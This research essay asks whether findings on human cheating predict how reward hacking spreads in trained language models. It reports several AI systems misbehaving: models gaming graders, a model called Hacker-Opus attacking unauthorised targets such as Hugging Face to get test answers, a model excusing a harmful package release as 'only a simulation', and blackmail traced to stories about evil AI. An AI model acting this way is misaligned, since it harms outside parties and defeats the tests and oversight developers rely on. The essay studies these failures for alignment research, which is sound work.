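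A commenter on LessWrong objected that the theory in *The persona selection model* could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, the commenter argued, so the theory would also have fit a model that stayed harmless after training on such code. A co-author of the post replied that the flaws in the training examples looked deliberate. He also pointed to a model that learned to use outdated names for birds and then answered as if it were the 19th century, saying the United States had 38 states. The commenter admitted that this was harder to explain away.

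If 1% of programmers are malicious, and a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as any other to write a given insecure answer, then the chance that a programmer is malicious is 9% after one such answer, 50% after two and 91% after three. Thousands of examples could therefore turn a weak suspicion into near certainty. But careless programmers repeat their mistakes, so each further example is weaker evidence than this calculation assumes. The commenter asked for surprising predictions, which would be a better test than explanations of known results.

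### Objections to the comparison

Jan Betley, in *RL creates split personas* (2026), doubts that a heavily trained model has a single character. In his account, a task that rewards cheating teaches a general lesson, that cheating is fine, and a conditional one, that cheating is fine in similar situations. Other tasks cancel much of the general lesson but leave part of the conditional one. Reinforcement learning also pushes a model to be consistent only if consistency helps it earn rewards. The same model can therefore cheat outrageously in some settings and behave well in others. Betley is confident that this view makes sense but says it is far from proven.

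The essay *How does reinforcement learning affect models* raises a broader objection, arguing that training finds whatever earns rewards, whether or not it matches any human-like character. Under enough reinforcement learning, a model's written reasoning can become harder to read and a less faithful account of how the model reached its answer, whereas it should stay human-like if training only chose among human-like characters. If so, even a perfect theory of human cheats would predict less about models as training increases. Marks and colleagues also think their theory could become less useful as developers train models more heavily, though they did not notice this happening during 2025.

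A commenter on Betley's essay preferred a comparison with addiction, in which training creates an urge that overrides the model's character and the model then makes excuses. Betley replied that addicts usually know they are doing wrong and want to stop, but he wasn't sure this was true of models. Another commenter pointed out that addicts seek out their drug, whereas training pushes a model from outside.

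### Does a model have a character to change?

The comparison holds only if something in the model affects its behaviour across many settings, as a person's character does. There is fairly good evidence for this. Besides the features OpenAI found, Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activity that control a model's character traits.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a pattern that tracks how closely a model stays in its usual Assistant character. In one test, the model drifted out of character while talking to a simulated user in distress and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the pattern within a safe range reduced the problem. According to Marks and colleagues, the same pattern exists before a model is trained as an assistant, when it seems to represent helpful, professional people. This supports their view that later training selects from characters the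 model has already learned. They warn, though, that patterns learned from human writing may be easier to find than new ones, which would make the evidence look too favourable.

The Assistant is also not neatly separate from the rest of the model, since its preferences can apparently affect the words the model writes for a user. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user tossed a coin to choose a task. Heads meant a harmless probability problem, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water. Claude completed the user's sentence with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of this test, the model showed no clear preference before assistant training.

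However, a model can have a character without having an opinion of it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, quoted in the discussion of *RL creates split personas*, describes a model that learned to cheat on many kinds of real training task but did not appear to be aware of this tendency. That counts against Amodei's version, in which the model judges itself, more than against the version by Marks and colleagues.

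### Keeping the lesson to its setting

Qi, Wright and colleagues describe this model, which they call Hacker-Opus, more fully in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026). They trained it on 80 sets of tasks with known loopholes, taken from Anthropic's own training. It then behaved well in tests without a clear grader or a high-scoring way to misbehave. They found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research.

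When there was a score to gain, Hacker-Opus behaved far worse. In a simulated computer security test, it was told that it had access to the real internet and could attack only certain targets. It attacked other organisations' systems anyway, even after describing them as real. In another simulation, it read notes from an earlier AI agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, but had stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus attacked the site to get the answers to its test. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

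Hacker-Opus is partly like the vehicle inspectors who quickly adopted each new garage's standards. In both cases, the rewards in a setting explain conduct better than a general loss of honesty does. But the inspectors learned how to handle one kind of test at one kind of garage, while Hacker-Opus seems to have learned how to handle any task with a grader. Developers and customers give models scored tasks all the time, so a habit limited to those tasks can still affect much of what a model does. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* reports that learning one exploit generally helped models discover and use others.

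A model that learns only a narrow kind of cheating can still do serious harm. Someone who cheats only on expense claims can do limited damage, and most of the human experiments measured petty dishonesty. But Hacker-Opus went from gaming tests to attacking outsiders, both in pursuit of a high score.

### Discomfort and excuses

One explanation for why people's lies grow is that each lie feels less uncomfortable than the last. Models sometimes write that they are distressed, especially after repeated harmful requests, but this doesn't show that they have a feeling that fades as they cheat. We can observe reluctance, meaning that a model rarely chooses to cheat at first. Training can reduce that reluctance simply by making the rewarded choice more likely.

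Betley describes how small misdeeds could still lead to larger ones. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does occasionally. Suppose a model would make a serious attack once in a million attempts, and training includes 10,000 attempts. The model will probably never attack during training, so training can't reward the attack. But if rewards for milder cheating raise the rate to one in 1,000, we should expect about ten attacks, and training can then make them common. This would be a real slippery slope, but it wouldn't depend on discomfort. It could also explain why Denison and colleagues' model tampered with its reward only after training on milder tasks.

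People's excuses for cheating have a closer counterpart in trained models. A well-behaved model is very unlikely to write that it is about to do something bad, so training has few such statements to reinforce. It may be more likely to write that the user wants the hack, or that nothing in the task is real. In one of Anthropic's security tests, the model Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a harmful software package would be wrong on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation because it didn't recognise the genuine certificates that secured its connections.

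"This is only a simulation" is an even broader excuse than "everybody does it", because it would excuse almost anything. Betley suspects that training favours general excuses like this because they help in many tasks. The idea resembles Bandura's moral disengagement, but it depends on which sentences lead to rewards, so it doesn't require the model to feel guilt.

### Guilt and the forces that push back

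People who have done something wrong may try to make up for it, although publication bias may account for much of that finding. During training, a model normally starts each task without a record of what it did in the last one, so it can't try to make up for having cheated earlier. Earlier cheating affects the model only through the changes that training has already made to it.

A model might still imitate remorse, because human writing often depicts guilty people. Adrianne LaNeave uses research on guilt, shame and the fear of disclosure to interpret a model's concealment, but labels as speculation the suggestions about why a model would behave this way. A model that copies ashamed people may copy their secrecy as readily as their wish to make amends.

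People also resist some rewards in advance. Most would refuse a device that directly stimulated the brain's reward system, even though using it would be intensely rewarding. The essay *Anthropic has some alignment problems* raises the question of how well training for good behaviour gives models similar resistance, and whether other training breaks it down. Developers can discourage cheating by penalising it, rewarding honest work and closing loopholes, but unlike guilt, these measures cover only the situations developers think to include.

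People who cheat in one setting usually still have reasons to be honest in others. A student who copies in exams still has friends who would mind if she lied to them and an employer who could dismiss her. These pressures may partly explain why experiments find so little spillover from cheating into other kinds of dishonesty. A model has no similar pressures in training unless its developers add them.

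### Permission

Marks and colleagues compare inoculation prompting to casting a child as a bully in a school play. Praise for the performance teaches the child to act, whereas praise for real bullying would teach the child to bully. The comparison makes the idea easy to understand, but they don't support the comparison with an experiment on children.

Neither the older nor the newer human results on dissonance are a reliable guide to how trained models behave. Dissonance research looks like a better source of evidence because an outside justification, such as an instruction, should weaken attitude change. However, instruction had no such effect on students in the 39-laboratory replication. If models worked like those students, inoculation prompting would fail, but it has worked well in some experiments on models and failed in others.

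The two kinds of permission also differ in whether they change the act itself. A student whom Festinger and Carlsmith paid $20 had a better excuse for lying than one paid $1, but both lied. A model that exploits a loophole because its instructions ask it to is arguably not cheating. Inoculation also worked on the habit of answering in Spanish, which needs no moral excuse, so relief from guilt can't be the whole explanation. And a student remembers afterwards that someone told her to lie, whereas a model has to act without the instruction once developers remove it.

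A larger reward may even have opposite effects in people and trained models. Dissonance theory predicts that people change their opinions less when they gain more by acting against them. But simple forms of reinforcement learning strengthen an answer more the further its score exceeds the average.

Amodei says that giving the model permission to cheat solved the problem in Anthropic's experiment. That may be too confident, since Dubiński and colleagues later found that misbehaviour could return when an inoculated model received different instructions.

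### Many repetitions, or a few

Most people in the human experiments cheated a handful of times for small sums and could treat it as a game. Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights, the numbers that produce all its later answers. Every copy of the model has the same changes, so a fault in a widely used model could appear wherever people use it, whereas a dishonest inspector affects one garage.

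The number of repetitions does not have a simple effect on how much a model learns. Jose and Stastny trained their models for only 24 steps. Their method compares several attempts at the same problem and strengthens those that score above the group's average. Suppose a model makes eight attempts, and only the two that cheat earn a point. The average is 0.25, so the cheating attempts are 0.75 above it and the honest ones 0.25 below, though the method then rescales these differences. Once all eight attempts cheat, they all earn one point, none is above average, and the model learns almost nothing more from that problem.

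Cheating should change a model most while it is still learning to cheat. In the runs that began with documents approving of reward hacking, misbehaviour stopped rising once the model cheated on nearly every attempt. A person who has cheated for ten years may have a deeply rooted habit, but cheating successfully a thousand more times may hardly change a model that already cheats every time. So we can't convert a number of human misdeeds into a number of training steps.

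### Learning from stories about cheats

If Marks and colleagues are right, rewarding a model for cheating establishes that the Assistant cheats, and the model fills in the rest of the Assistant's character from what it has learned about cheats. A novelist does something similar when she has written about a clerk who steals from the till and must decide whether he also lies to his wife. She will probably have him lie, even if she doesn't believe that stealing turned him into a liar. She only needs to believe that thieves tend to be liars, or that her readers expect it.

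The human experiments have found little support for the idea that rewarded cheating makes people less honest elsewhere, but this doesn't imply that the effect is weak in models. A model could learn that people who cheat in one setting are, on average, less honest in others, or it could pick up the way people write about cheats. Either would make its own cheating spread. Even if a lasting trait explains all of the correlation between different kinds of cheating in people, rewarding a model for copying could make it less honest in other tasks, because it has learned that copying and other dishonesty go together.

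Rewarding a model for cheating could make it much less honest in general, even if it has learned only the true correlation between different kinds of dishonesty in people. A single dishonest act tells us little about how a person will behave elsewhere, but a model that cheats on almost every task is more like a child who cheats on test after test, and repeated cheating is a better guide to other conduct. Human writing may also exaggerate the correlation, since villains in stories are rarely dishonest in only one way.

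Some experiments suggest that a learned association can shape the effects of later training even if it is arbitrary. Jose and Stastny found that learning to cheat made a model judge acts by their consequences more often, but only if it had first trained on documents linking cheating with that kind of judgment. They also cite Li and colleagues, who used documents to link two unrelated traits, certain tastes in cheese and pro-American values. Training a model to have one trait could then bring out the other.

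Models may be influenced by writing about AI as well as writing about people. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that training a model on documents that merely discussed Claude's tendency to cheat could make it cheat more or less. In May 2026, The Next Web reported that Anthropic had traced blackmail by its models to internet stories about evil AI. The outlet called the explanation plausible but doubted it was complete.

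These results show that learned associations can affect which behaviors spread, but they don't show that beliefs about cheats caused the results in Anthropic's coding experiment. No study appears to have measured how strongly human writing links cheating with other vices and compared that with which behaviors spread in models. Researchers could ask people to guess how likely someone who cheats on coding tests is to lie, steal or blackmail. If models that learn to cheat also start misbehaving in roughly the ways people guess, and not in the ways real cheats misbehave more often, that would be good evidence that learned beliefs cause the spread.

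### Where the inferences fail

Even if most people who cheat in exams become decent colleagues, it does not follow that a model that cheats in training will behave well elsewhere. People's decency may depend on relationships and punishments that the model lacks, and the model may have learned a stronger link between cheating and villainy than really exists. The human experiments are also too imprecise to rule out modest spillover in people.

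It is no better to argue the opposite, that a model that games a test will end up seeking power because small lies grow into large frauds in people. The human evidence for escalation is thin, and exposed frauds are a biased sample. Hacker-Opus did become dangerous in pursuit of high scores, but it showed no broader goals in Anthropic's tests, and other models have learned to cheat with almost no wider misbehaviour. Developers can also correct a model in ways that are impossible with a person, such as going back to a copy from before it learned to cheat, closing the loophole and training it again.
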